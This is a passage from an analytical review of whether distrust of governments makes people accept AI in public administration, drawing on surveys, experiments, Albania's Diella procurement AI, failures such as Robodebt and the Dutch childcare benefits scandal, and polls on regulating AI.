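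The question did not mention politicians. The comparison with them comes from the report's summary and from IE University's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, and news outlets repeated it. A respondent could have answered yes while assuming that ministers would stay in charge and let AI handle tasks such as managing the electricity grid.

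The 2019 report says the result "probably relates to the growing mistrust" of governments and politicians, but none of its published findings is about how much respondents trusted either.

The 2021 question did mention politicians. It asked people how they would feel about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI that "would have access to your data to maximise your interests". In *European Tech Insights 2021 (Part II)*, the centre reports that 51% of Europeans were in favour, 16% of them strongly. As König pointed out, some may simply have wanted a smaller parliament. The question also described the AI as working for the respondent, which most people don't expect of a politician.

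Six countries took part in both polls. The table shows the share in favour each time.

| Country | 2019: AI makes important decisions | 2021: AI gets seats in a smaller parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |

Support in Spain was 40 points higher in 2021, while support in the United Kingdom was unchanged. With roughly 250 to 320 people per country, each figure could be off by about six points, which is far too little to explain the Spanish increase. The new wording is a more likely explanation than the pandemic, though the pandemic may have changed some minds. Spaniards may have liked the idea of fewer parliamentarians more than Britons did.

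IE University again attributed the result to discontent with politics. *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (Sharecast News, 2021) quotes the centre's academic director, Oscar Jonsson, on a "decades long decline of belief in democracy". The 2021 poll asked what would most improve people's belief in democracy, and Europeans and Americans both put ending corruption first. If people who gave that answer were also keener on AI parliamentarians, that would be some evidence of substitution, but the centre did not publish the comparison.

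Another question in the 2021 poll gave people a fairer choice between a human and an AI to decide on their welfare payments or on a visa to work abroad. The introduction favoured the AI by describing it as often more accurate than humans. Even so, 70% of Europeans chose the human for welfare payments and about two-thirds did for the visa. In France, which had the lowest trust in government of any OECD member in 2025, only 24% chose AI for welfare payments, compared with a European average of 30%.

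Newer polls are equally mixed. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* found that 90% of Europeans preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. But The Washington Times (2025) reports a poll of likely American voters aged 18 to 39 in which 41% would support giving an advanced AI control of most public policy, if AI keeps improving. The Heartland Institute, which co-sponsored the poll, linked this to young voters' belief that the current system is failing them. As with the Romanian polls on corruption and AI, overall percentages cannot show whether the people who believe the system is failing them are the same people who support AI control.

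### A central banker from the other party

Stronger evidence for substitution comes from an American experiment that changed how people saw an official but kept the AI the same. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) asked about 2,500 people in summer 2024 whether AI should set the base interest rate. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, normally sets this rate, and its chair at the time was Jerome Powell. President Trump, a Republican, first appointed Powell, and President Biden, a Democrat, reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully describe him as either party's choice.

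People were more supportive of handing the decision to AI when they read that a president from the other party, rather than their own, had appointed Powell. DiGiuseppe and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people prefer an official from their own side to AI but see AI as less partisan than an official from the other side.

DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that coming to see Powell as the other party's appointee raised support for AI by over 45%. This is the effect among people whose view of him changed because of the description they read, known as the complier average causal effect. It is not the share of Americans who want AI to set interest rates. Some respondents already knew who had appointed Powell or did not change their minds, so the average effect across all respondents must have been smaller. For example, if a description changes the view of one person in five and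 raises average support by 2 points, and it works only by changing that view, the effect among the people it persuaded is 10 points.

The experiment varied party rather than trust, but the two are related. *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2025) found that from 2001 to 2023, people from the president's party always trusted the Federal Reserve most. But after Trump returned to office in 2025, Republicans still trusted it less than Democrats did. Party is therefore only a rough guide to whom people trust.

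The result may not apply to many other government decisions. Setting interest rates is technical, and most people never deal with the person who does it. People may find it easier to imagine a neutral machine choosing an interest rate than deciding whether a family can keep its benefits. Still, the AI was the same in both versions, so the experiment is good evidence that disliking an official can make people more willing to give that official's job to AI.

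### AI in place of politicians

Surveys that ask about politicians in general find much less support for replacing them with AI. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) analysed answers from 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents to two more questions in their November 2024 surveys. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, their support for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

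The table shows average support and the coefficient for trust in government, which respondents rated from 1 to 7. The fuller model adds three attitudes to AI, as in the researchers' work on administrative tasks.

| Country and use | Average support | Trust, basic model | Trust, fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AI assists | 2.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| UK, AI decides | 1.40 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Japan, AI assists | 2.48 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
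| Japan, AI decides | 2.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

In Japan, people with more trust were more accepting of AI that makes decisions in place of politicians. This relationship was statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if distrust made people want to replace politicians. In the UK, more trusting people were more open to AI that helps parliamentarians, but trust had no statistically detectable relationship with acceptance of AI that replaces them. Pickering and colleagues therefore go too far when they summarise trust as increasing acceptance in both countries.

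One reason may be that nearly four in five British respondents chose the lowest rating, which leaves little variation for trust to predict. Expressing both trust and support in standard deviations partly corrects for this. The basic British coefficient is then about 0.13 for AI that assists and 0.04 for AI that decides. In Japan, where opposition was milder, the corresponding coefficients are about 0.10 and 0.06.

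Another possible reason is that trust transfer and substitution both occur and roughly cancel out. Researchers could separate the two effects by also asking survey respondents to rate the politicians.

The results on ideology hint at a partisan effect like the one in the Federal Reserve experiment. In Britain, where a Labour government had taken office four months before the survey, support for AI that makes decisions was about 0.4 points higher at the right end of the left–right scale than at the left end. In Japan, where conservatives led the government, the estimates lean the other way but are not significant. Pickering and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that conservative Britons associate AI with economic growth and national competitiveness. Repeating the British survey under a Conservative government would help show which explanation is better.

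German respondents were slightly more favourable to replacing people with AI. König asked about six uses of AI, from routine administrative tasks to AI that competes in elections. Only routine tasks scored above the scale's midpoint. About 10% of respondents scored 3 or higher out of 5 for the two uses in which AI would replace politicians.

König measured political support in three ways: satisfaction with how democracy works, discontent with politicians, and trust in five institutions, including the federal government and the public administration. None of them was significantly related to support for AI in administration or for AI that assists politicians. But people who were more satisfied with democracy were less supportive of AI that replaces politicians. Trust in institutions was also negatively related to support for AI that replaces politicians when König left the other two measures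 out of the model.

König calls this very weak evidence that people see AI as an answer to democracy's failings. That seems fair, since discontent with politicians was not significantly related to any of the three kinds of use, and it is the measure closest to the usual argument for substitution. People unhappy with politics may want something else, such as more chances to take part in it.

Supporters of populism were also less willing to let AI replace politicians. König defined populism as the wish for politics to carry out the true will of the people as directly as possible. The result fits that definition, since a system that calculates the best policy has no obvious need for the public's input. König deliberately left anger at elites out of the measure, so the result does not show that people who are angry with politicians reject AI.

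People may consider who would control the AI, which could explain why an unwelcome central banker makes AI more attractive but distrust of the government does not. An American who dislikes Powell's connection to the other party can imagine the Federal Reserve using AI without that connection. A Briton who distrusts the whole government may expect that government to choose and instruct the AI. No study has tested this explanation, and the American experiment also differs from the surveys in method, country and type of decision.

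### Officials from another group

People may also distrust officials because they expect prejudice. Research on representative bureaucracy, a public service whose staff resemble the population, finds that people often think better of officials who share their background. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2022) used this idea to compare officials with AI in a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of the options.

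American participants compared two reviewers who would check welfare applications for completeness and eligibility. Each reviewer could be an official or an AI system, and the researchers varied features such as the official's race and gender and the amount of training. Participants chose the reviewer they preferred and predicted how efficient, consistent and equitable each would be.

Participants of all races generally preferred a Black female official with five or six years of training. Black participants preferred Black officials to AI but had no clear preference between AI and officials of other races. Overall, participants expected AI to be more efficient than officials but to treat people less equitably.

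This is a limited form of substitution, because replacing a Black official with one from another group removed Black participants' preference for the human but did not make them prefer AI. The experiment used race as a stand-in for how participants might feel about an official and did not test trust directly. Some participants may also have favoured the Black official because that seemed the socially acceptable answer.

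Gaozhao and colleagues deliberately chose a routine task, in which race might matter less than in policing or schools. They cite research by Miller and Keiser in which disadvantaged communities did prefer automation, but only in policing, where relations between officials and people of colour have long been hostile. The automation in that research followed simple fixed rules. A speed camera, for example, applies the same limit whoever is driving, but a system that learns from past arrests may seem less neutral.

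### Claimants and the benefits office

Benefit claimants seem to want AI less than other people do, though they might be expected to want it more if bad experiences with officials made people want AI. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 987 people in the United States, about a fifth of them claimants, and 1,462 in the United Kingdom, about half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes.

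Each person considered a series of choices between a public servant and an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. In the American study, the public servant took eight weeks. The AI was one to six weeks faster, but its rate of wrongful rejections was 5 to 30 percentage points higher. People answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

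On average, Americans accepted a rise of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week of waiting saved, and Britons accepted 5 points. At the American rate, an AI that was three weeks faster would lose its advantage if it wrongly rejected about seven more claims in every hundred.

Claimants were less willing than others to choose the AI in all 36 American combinations and all 20 British ones. The gap averaged 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in the United Kingdom. Fear of wrongful rejection cannot fully explain the gap, because the American gap was widest, at about 13 points, where the AI was only slightly faster and made only slightly more errors.

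The British study also included an AI that was as fast and accurate as the officials. People still leaned towards the humans, with an average answer of 45.4. Telling participants that claimants could appeal a rejection made them believe an appeal was possible, but did not significantly change their preferences.

These results count against the idea that the people who depend most on officials most want to replace them. They do not rule out substitution, because Dong and colleagues did not report whether people who distrusted benefits officials preferred AI more than others did. Claimants may trust their caseworkers, or they may dislike them but fear a computer more. The choices described officials as slow but gave no reason to think they were hostile or dishonest.

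The researchers also asked some participants to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to choose the AI by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 points in the United Kingdom, even though the British participants could earn money for accurate guesses. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct.

British participants also said how their trust in the government would change if it replaced public servants with each AI program. Across the choices, greater reluctance to use the AI correlated with a greater expected loss of trust (0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among others). According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), this means that people who resent AI in welfare decisions have less trust in governments that use it. But participants were predicting their reactions to a described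 program, not reporting how much they already trusted the government. A program that wrongly rejects many claims would score badly on both questions. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of whether distrustful people are more or less willing to accept AI.

### Corrupt officials

Corruption should be a strong reason for people to prefer AI to human officials, because software can't take bribes. Albania's government made a similar argument when it appointed an AI "minister" for public procurement in 2025. The 72% of Romanians who thought AI could help reduce corruption may have reasoned the same way. But people who think the state is corrupt may also expect officials to tamper with the AI.

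Research on consumers suggests that many people think of AI as having no ulterior motives. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 302 people considered using AI either to enforce existing moral rules or to make moral decisions. Those who considered enforcement were more open to AI. When explaining their answers, 35% of them mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered decisions. The decision group more often said that each moral situation is unique, which they thought called for a human.

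If the same holds for government, distrust of officials should make AI more attractive for jobs such as checking that the cheapest qualified bidder won a contract, but should matter less for jobs that require judgement, such as deciding whether a parent deserves a second chance. However, the participants were considering consumer settings, and an AI that enforces a company's rules raises different worries from one that a minister controls.

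In another study, *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), participants chose whom to ask for guidance in 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. The options were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. These choices may not predict how people feel about officials such as tax inspectors, so the study may support substitution less directly than its title suggests.

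No published experiment seems to have varied how corrupt an official is and then offered people AI as a replacement. Peyton's experiments used information about corruption but measured support for redistribution, and Karpa and Rochlitz did not offer a choice between a digital tool and a corrupt official.

An experiment could test both effects of corruption at once. Half the participants would read about a permit office whose clerks take bribes, and half about an honest one. Within each half, some would learn that the minister responsible for the office controls the AI, and others that an independent body does. Everyone would then choose between a clerk and the AI. If people see AI as honest, bribery should lead more of them to choose the AI, whoever controls it. If they expect a corrupt government to corrupt its AI, bribery should have this effect mainly when the independent body is in control.

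Such an experiment would be most useful in a country where people pay bribes for permits. Someone who has never paid one has to imagine what a corrupt office is like, and may find it easier to believe that a new computer system would end the bribery.

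## What happened when governments deployed AI and automated systems

Albania would be a good place for such an experiment. In a 2023 poll, 81.3% of Albanians thought petty corruption was widespread and 81.5% thought grand corruption was, according to UNDP's *Presentation of "Trust in Governance 2023" Opinion Poll Findings*. Two years later the government announced that an AI would take over public procurement, the buying of goods and services from private companies. Albania's experience and older failures in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Australia can show how people behave once a system affects them and whether it does what the government says, which surveys about imaginary systems cannot.

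### Diella, from chatbot to minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal for public services. *The World's First AI-Powered Minister Tests the Future of Government* (Pillay, 2025) reports that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) created it with Microsoft by further training a version of OpenAI's GPT model.

On 11 September 2025 Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of his new cabinet. It would award all public tenders, according to Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025). Rama used a simple form of the substitution argument, saying that Diella has no personal interests and that "she has no cousins", who are "a big issue in Albania".

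Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the president's decree on the cabinet did not list Diella as a minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The opposition challenged the appointment in court.

Rama therefore controls the AI that is supposed to keep politicians out of tenders. This would correspond to the version of the permit-office experiment in which people who expect corruption have the least reason to prefer the AI.

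### What Diella decides

By October 2025 Diella had not handled any procurement, and the plan was much more modest than the announcement. According to Pillay, Diella would draft a contract's terms of reference, specify who is eligible to bid, set a maximum price, and check that the submitted documents are valid. A human procurement expert would approve the result each time.

Eligibility rules can determine who wins a contract, even though none of these tasks involves choosing the winner. If a road contract is open only to companies that have built three tunnels in the past five years, and only one company has, no other company can win.

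Kayser-Bril argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that AI could even make rigging tenders safer. Collusion between an official and a company is risky for both, whereas someone who altered the software or its training data might favour a company without leaving a trace. This argument depends on nobody being able to audit the system. AKSHI's director of AI told Pillay that the agency logs and monitors everything. However, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

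Accounts of what Diella has done since its appointment conflict. *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a January 2026 New York Times article, describes a system that helps people apply for services and should soon assess which bidders are best qualified. It also cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote in December 2025 that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. But two months later, Shehu (2026) found in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was technically still a chatbot. An Albanian IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence of it making decisions on its own.

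This may have changed recently. On 17 November 2026 Prime Minister Rama presented a new centralised model of procurement. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026) quotes him as saying that everything goes through Diella, while Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports more cautiously that AI "will analyse" risk. Only six days earlier, according to 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026), he had described procurement run entirely by AI as an aim. A tender can go through a system without the system deciding it, and there still seems to be no public evidence that Diella has chosen a winner.

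### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's court for corruption and organised crime ordered house arrest for senior AKSHI officials, including the director and deputy director. Prosecutors accuse officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy and two technology company owners, but had not indicted anyone. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. The investigation was still open on the first anniversary of Diella's appointment, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

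The officials accused of rigging tenders led the agency that runs Diella, so Albanians have less reason to see it as independent of officials. Mark Marku, a media scholar at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the allegations inevitably affect Diella's credibility. Trust transfer predicts the same, but nobody seems to have polled Albanians about Diella before and after the arrests. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the AI.

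Prosecutors also suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. When bidders are afraid, a low number of appeals may not indicate, as it normally would, that they think a process is fair.

### Why heavy use of e-Albania is not acceptance

The available polls measure trust in Albanian institutions in general, not opinions of Diella. In the Balkan Barometer, a regional survey, only 11.6% of Albanians trusted public institutions in 2024, compared with 24.6% across the Western Balkans, according to Social Europe's *Albania's AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust*. In another poll, reported by the Tirana Times, one in three trusted the government and 22% trusted parliament. Albania is a low-trust state by either poll. A Lowy Institute commentary describes the project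 as remote from everyday life for rural people with poor internet access, but offers no data.

Without polls, use gives only a rough indication of whether the public accepts Diella. By October 2025 it had handled almost a million interactions and issued over 36,000 documents, or about one for every 27 interactions. Those are large numbers for a country of about 2.4 million people, although one person can account for many interactions.

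But Albanians have little choice about using the portal. The government closed most of its service counters in 2022, and Rama now says 95% of services are online. He praised AKSHI's staff in a speech published by the Albanian Government, saying that if the agency's lights went out, "Albania would return to the stone age in terms of public services". A parent who needs a certificate to enrol a child in school will use e-Albania whatever they think of Rama, AKSHI or AI.

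People may be able to complete an application without asking the chatbot anything, so the share of applicants who choose to consult it, and the share who use it again, would be a better measure of whether people accept the chatbot. But someone who is happy for Diella to find the right form may not want it to award a road contract.

The actor Anila Bisha is suing the government for €1 million in damages. She says she agreed to lend her face and voice to a chatbot for one year, and that nobody told her they would be used for an AI minister. The government rejects her claim.

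### Four older systems

The older cases involve much simpler technology than Diella, and only one clearly used machine learning.

| System | Technology | Years in use | People or grades affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits model | Machine learning, then checks by officials | 2013–2019 | About 26,000 parents wrongly accused in the wider scandal (2005–2019) |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Data matching with a secret risk model | 2014–2020 | No reliable count |
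| A-level grading, England | Statistical formula | August 2020 | About 280,000 grades lowered |
| Robodebt, Australia | Simple arithmetic | 2015–2019 | About 433,000 people |

The Dutch figure is an early official estimate. The government later recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims.

### Dutch childcare benefits and SyRI

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance in advance for childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 a machine-learning model scored applications by their risk of being wrong, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that the officials did not know why an application had received a high score. The Dutch data protection authority had ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and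 discriminatory.

Most of the harm came from what the tax authority did after it ran the model. It read the law to mean that a parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of the childcare bill, could have to repay a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. It also refused payment plans to parents it labelled as grossly negligent or deliberately dishonest. Some accusations began with officials' own investigations of childcare agencies, and others predated the model. It is therefore unclear how many of the parents would have avoided harm if the authority had never used AI.

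Parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began contesting the accusations in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then uncovered the scale of the problem. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

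The court case about SyRI, which people often confuse with this scandal, concerned a separate system. SyRI combined data on work, benefits, taxes, housing, debts and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government said that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but the judges could not check this because the government kept the risk model secret.

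Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers took the Dutch state to court over SyRI. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The court made no finding on how many people, if any, SyRI had wrongly accused. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI's investigations had not found any new fraud.

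### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide university places. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, then used a formula to correct for estimates that were too generous.

The formula based grades mainly on a school's past results, adjusted for how well its current pupils had done in earlier exams. If 10% of a school's recent chemistry pupils had received the top grade, about 10% of its 2020 class would too, and the teachers' ranking determined which pupils. An exceptional pupil at a school with no history of top grades was unlikely to get one. In very small classes the formula had too little data, so pupils received the grades their teachers had estimated. This favoured private schools, which have more small classes.

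On results day, 13 August, pupils learned that the formula had lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had estimated. They protested outside the education ministry, and on 17 August the government restored the teachers' estimates wherever they were higher. This raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths, so some of the lowered grades had been justified, but the formula could not identify which teachers had been too generous.

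### Robodebt

Robodebt compared the income that Australian benefit claimants had reported every two weeks with the annual income in their tax records. If a claimant did not provide payslips to explain a difference, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 a fortnight. The system would treat them as having earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits without reporting it, and would issue a demand for repayment.

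Officials had used averaging before, but a person normally made further checks. Robodebt removed most of those checks and made claimants prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. Claimants, journalists and legal aid lawyers publicised the errors from late 2016. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had died by suicide after the state pursued them for debts.

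About 381,000 people had paid A$751 million towards these unlawful debts, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. Repayment was a poor measure of acceptance, and an agency that relied on it would have judged Robodebt a great success. Trust mattered mainly for people who paid because they assumed that the government had calculated their debts correctly. Others paid because they were frightened or could not find old payslips.

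### Whether trust protected these systems

Only the Netherlands was clearly a high-trust country when its system failed. In Australia in 2016, just 26% of voters thought people in government could be trusted, according to the Australian Election Study, a survey run after every federal election. The cases are therefore not a neat comparison between high-trust countries and low-trust Albania.

Trust did not keep any of the systems in use once the public understood what they did. It may have helped some of them last longer, but a simpler explanation is that the harm was hard to see. The English formula lasted four days because every pupil got the results on the same morning and most could learn what their teachers had predicted. Dutch parents received their demands separately, often assumed that they had made a mistake, and could not see the risk score. The harm from Robodebt was partly visible,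 since people could check the arithmetic if they still had their payslips, and the scheme continued for about three years after the first wave of bad publicity.

Trust among courts and officials may have mattered more than trust among the public. *Ongekend onrecht* criticised Dutch administrative judges, who for years had upheld the tax authority's harsh reading of the law. Parents who distrusted the authority from the start could do little while the courts agreed with it.

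In Albania, by contrast, the AI system Diella met with distrust before it had done any procurement work. When it first appeared in parliament, opposition politicians protested so loudly that the speaker ended the debate after 25 minutes. Prime Minister Edi Rama kept it anyway. A government with a secure majority can apparently keep an AI system going without much trust, at least while the system has few consequences.

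### Whether the failures lowered trust

The largest recorded fall in trust was in the Netherlands. *De laag-vertrouwensamenleving* ("The low-trust society"; Engbersen et al., 2021) reports that trust in the national government fell from nearly 70% in April 2020 to under 30% in September 2021. Between those dates, the cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal.

But the first figure comes from the start of the pandemic, when trust rose in many countries, and the second from a period of disputed COVID-19 rules and unusually long coalition talks. The scandal probably contributed to the fall, but we can't tell from these two numbers how much. Voters also did not punish the four governing parties, which together went from 76 seats to 78 in the election two months after the resignation.

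Trust in government hardly changed in Australia between 2016, shortly before Robodebt expanded, and 2019. In the Australian Election Study, the share who thought people in government could be trusted was 26% in 2016 and 25% in 2019. It rose to 30% in 2022, just after voters had elected a new government.

Robodebt could still have destroyed trust among the people it harmed without visibly changing the national average. It targeted 433,000 people, only about 2% of Australian adults. If 26% of them had trusted the government beforehand and all of those had stopped, the national figure would have fallen by about half a percentage point, which is too little for a survey of some 2,000 people to detect.

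The 26,000 parents in the Dutch scandal were an even smaller share of the population, about 0.2% of adults, so any large national effect must have come through people who heard about the scandal in the news. To measure the effect on victims, researchers would have to interview them separately and compare them with similar claimants who were not affected.

No survey seems to have measured the same people's trust in government just before and just after exam results day in England. Ordinary polls from that summer also reflect what people thought of the government's handling of the pandemic.

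None of these cases separates the effect of AI from the effect of bad administration. Robodebt did as much damage by averaging incomes as a machine-learning model could have. If such failures make people wary of government AI, older and simpler programs probably contribute to that wariness too.

### Why scandals are a biased sample

All four older systems are well known because they failed or lost in court. Systems that work, or that fail without attracting attention, rarely make the news. According to Pillay, American federal agencies alone had reported more than 1,700 uses of AI by the end of 2024, and the public has heard of hardly any of them. A list of scandals cannot show how often systems fail, or whether they fail more often where trust is low.

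The Dutch and Australian failures came to light because claimants found lawyers, journalists could publish, and an ombudsman or a court took up the matter. Where those institutions are weak, a similar system could run for decades without becoming a scandal. The well-known cases may therefore come disproportionately from countries whose institutions work fairly well, which would make high trust look less protective than it is.

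Studying systems from the start, before anyone knows whether they will fail, would avoid this problem. This is still possible with Diella because its role in procurement is only beginning. Pollsters could ask Albanians now, and again in a year, how much they trust the government and whether they accept AI in tenders. Researchers could also count how many companies bid for each contract. Unlike the users of e-Albania, companies can stay away, and many presumably do when they think the winner has already been chosen. If they come to believe Diella has made tenders fairer, more of them should bid.

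## Whom the public trusts to regulate AI

Governments both use AI and regulate it, including the systems that companies sell to the public and to the state. People can hold separate opinions about whether AI needs regulation, who should write the rules and whether the rules will work. Similarly, someone may want restaurants inspected, think the city should do it rather than the restaurant trade, and still expect the inspectors to take bribes.

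Trust in government seems to have little effect on whether people want AI regulated, and somewhat more on whether they want the government to regulate it. Whether they expect regulation to work depends heavily on what they think of the country or party in charge.

The evidence comes mainly from two surveys. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 adults in seven countries whether AI needs regulation and who should write it. For *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The first two columns of figures in the table show Lundgren and Tallberg's results, and the last shows Pew's.

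| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Chose rules by government over rules by technology firms | Trust own country to regulate AI effectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 59% | Not surveyed |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 55% | 57% |
| United States | 5.40 | 52% | 44% |
| Germany | 5.30 | 55% | 70% |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 48% | 36% |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 47% | 64% |
| India | 4.77 | 51% | 89% |

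Indians wanted AI regulation the least and were by far the most confident that their country could do it well. Americans wanted it more but were half as confident in their own country's ability to do so.

### Demand for regulation

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents from online panels how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average in every country was above the scale's midpoint of 4. Because the question doesn't mention a regulator, it overlaps less with measures of trust in government than most of the questions in earlier sections do. A person who distrusts the government can still agree, with courts, companies or the United Nations in mind as the regulator.

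People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low trust, after controls for age, education, income, ideology, country and several attitudes. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.03 to 0.28, so the true difference could be zero. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, and people aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35. Even at the top of its range, the effect of trust is less than half as large as either of these differences.

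*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that Americans with more trust in government were more supportive of regulating AI. This may not conflict with Lundgren and Tallberg's result, since the relation in the American survey was small when trust was measured with a single question, and Lundgren and Tallberg's interval includes a small positive relation. They also give one estimate for all seven countries, so a positive relation in some countries could be cancelling a negative one in others.

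Trust in government made no clear difference to support for AI regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's model. Trusting people tend to worry less about AI, which might make them want less regulation (trust had a correlation of −0.26 with seeing AI as a risk). But this cannot explain the result, because the model compares people who are about equally worried. Perhaps distrust gives people reasons both to support and to oppose regulation, since they may want someone to restrain technology companies and also fear what officials would do with the power.

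The ranking of countries is less reliable than the overall level of support, because some people tend to agree with any survey statement and this tendency varies between countries. Chinese respondents rated every regulatory proposal higher than respondents elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a difference in how people use rating scales. China's first place in the table may have the same cause.

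### Governments or technology firms

To find out what kind of regulation people wanted, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
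- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

The proposal's purpose mattered most. A proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only 2.9 points more likely if it came from government instead of firms. These figures slightly understate people's preferences, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same kind of author, so people could not choose one kind over the other. In the remaining pairs, the government's proposal won about 52 or 53 times out of 100. The percentages in the table use the same conversion.

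People may not have had much of a preference before they took the survey, and many probably formed one as they answered. The three topics appeared in random order, and the preference for government was significantly weaker on whichever topic came first. The published estimates imply a gap of about half a percentage point on the first topic, compared with roughly four points on the later ones.

The preference for government was clearest in policing, at 4.6 points, followed by warfare at 3.4. There was no clear preference in the workplace. Policing and warfare are uses of AI by the state, so people who chose government there were choosing to let the state write its own rules. That doesn't necessarily show strong trust in government, because the only alternative was rules written by technology firms, some of which sell these systems. The experiment didn't offer an independent regulator, so it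 can't show whom people would choose if they distrusted both government and the firms.

Lundgren and Tallberg also split respondents at the median level of trust in government. The more trusting half preferred government over firms more strongly than the less trusting half did. This result is the most relevant to low-trust states, but it is exploratory because it was not among the eight hypotheses they had registered in advance.

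Researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by luck. Lundgren and Tallberg explored whether four characteristics (trust in government, knowledge of AI, trust in the United Nations and trust in technology companies) were related to three kinds of preference. If none of those 12 relations existed and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual threshold. The finding about trust in government is more believable than that figure suggests, because it goes in the direction almost anyone would have predicted.

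A bigger worry is that the comparison may partly reflect differences between countries. Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government. If they also made up a large share of the more trusting half, that half would favour government more even if trust made no difference within any country. Lundgren and Tallberg could check this by repeating the comparison within each country.

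People who distrust government tend to distrust technology companies too, so distrust of government does not necessarily benefit firms. The correlation between the two kinds of trust was 0.44. Even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred rules written by government.

Social position made a larger difference. The gap in favour of government was 8.6 points larger among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. This comparison is also exploratory, but officials and the experts they consult mostly belong to the first group, so they could easily overestimate how much the rest of the public prefers government regulation.

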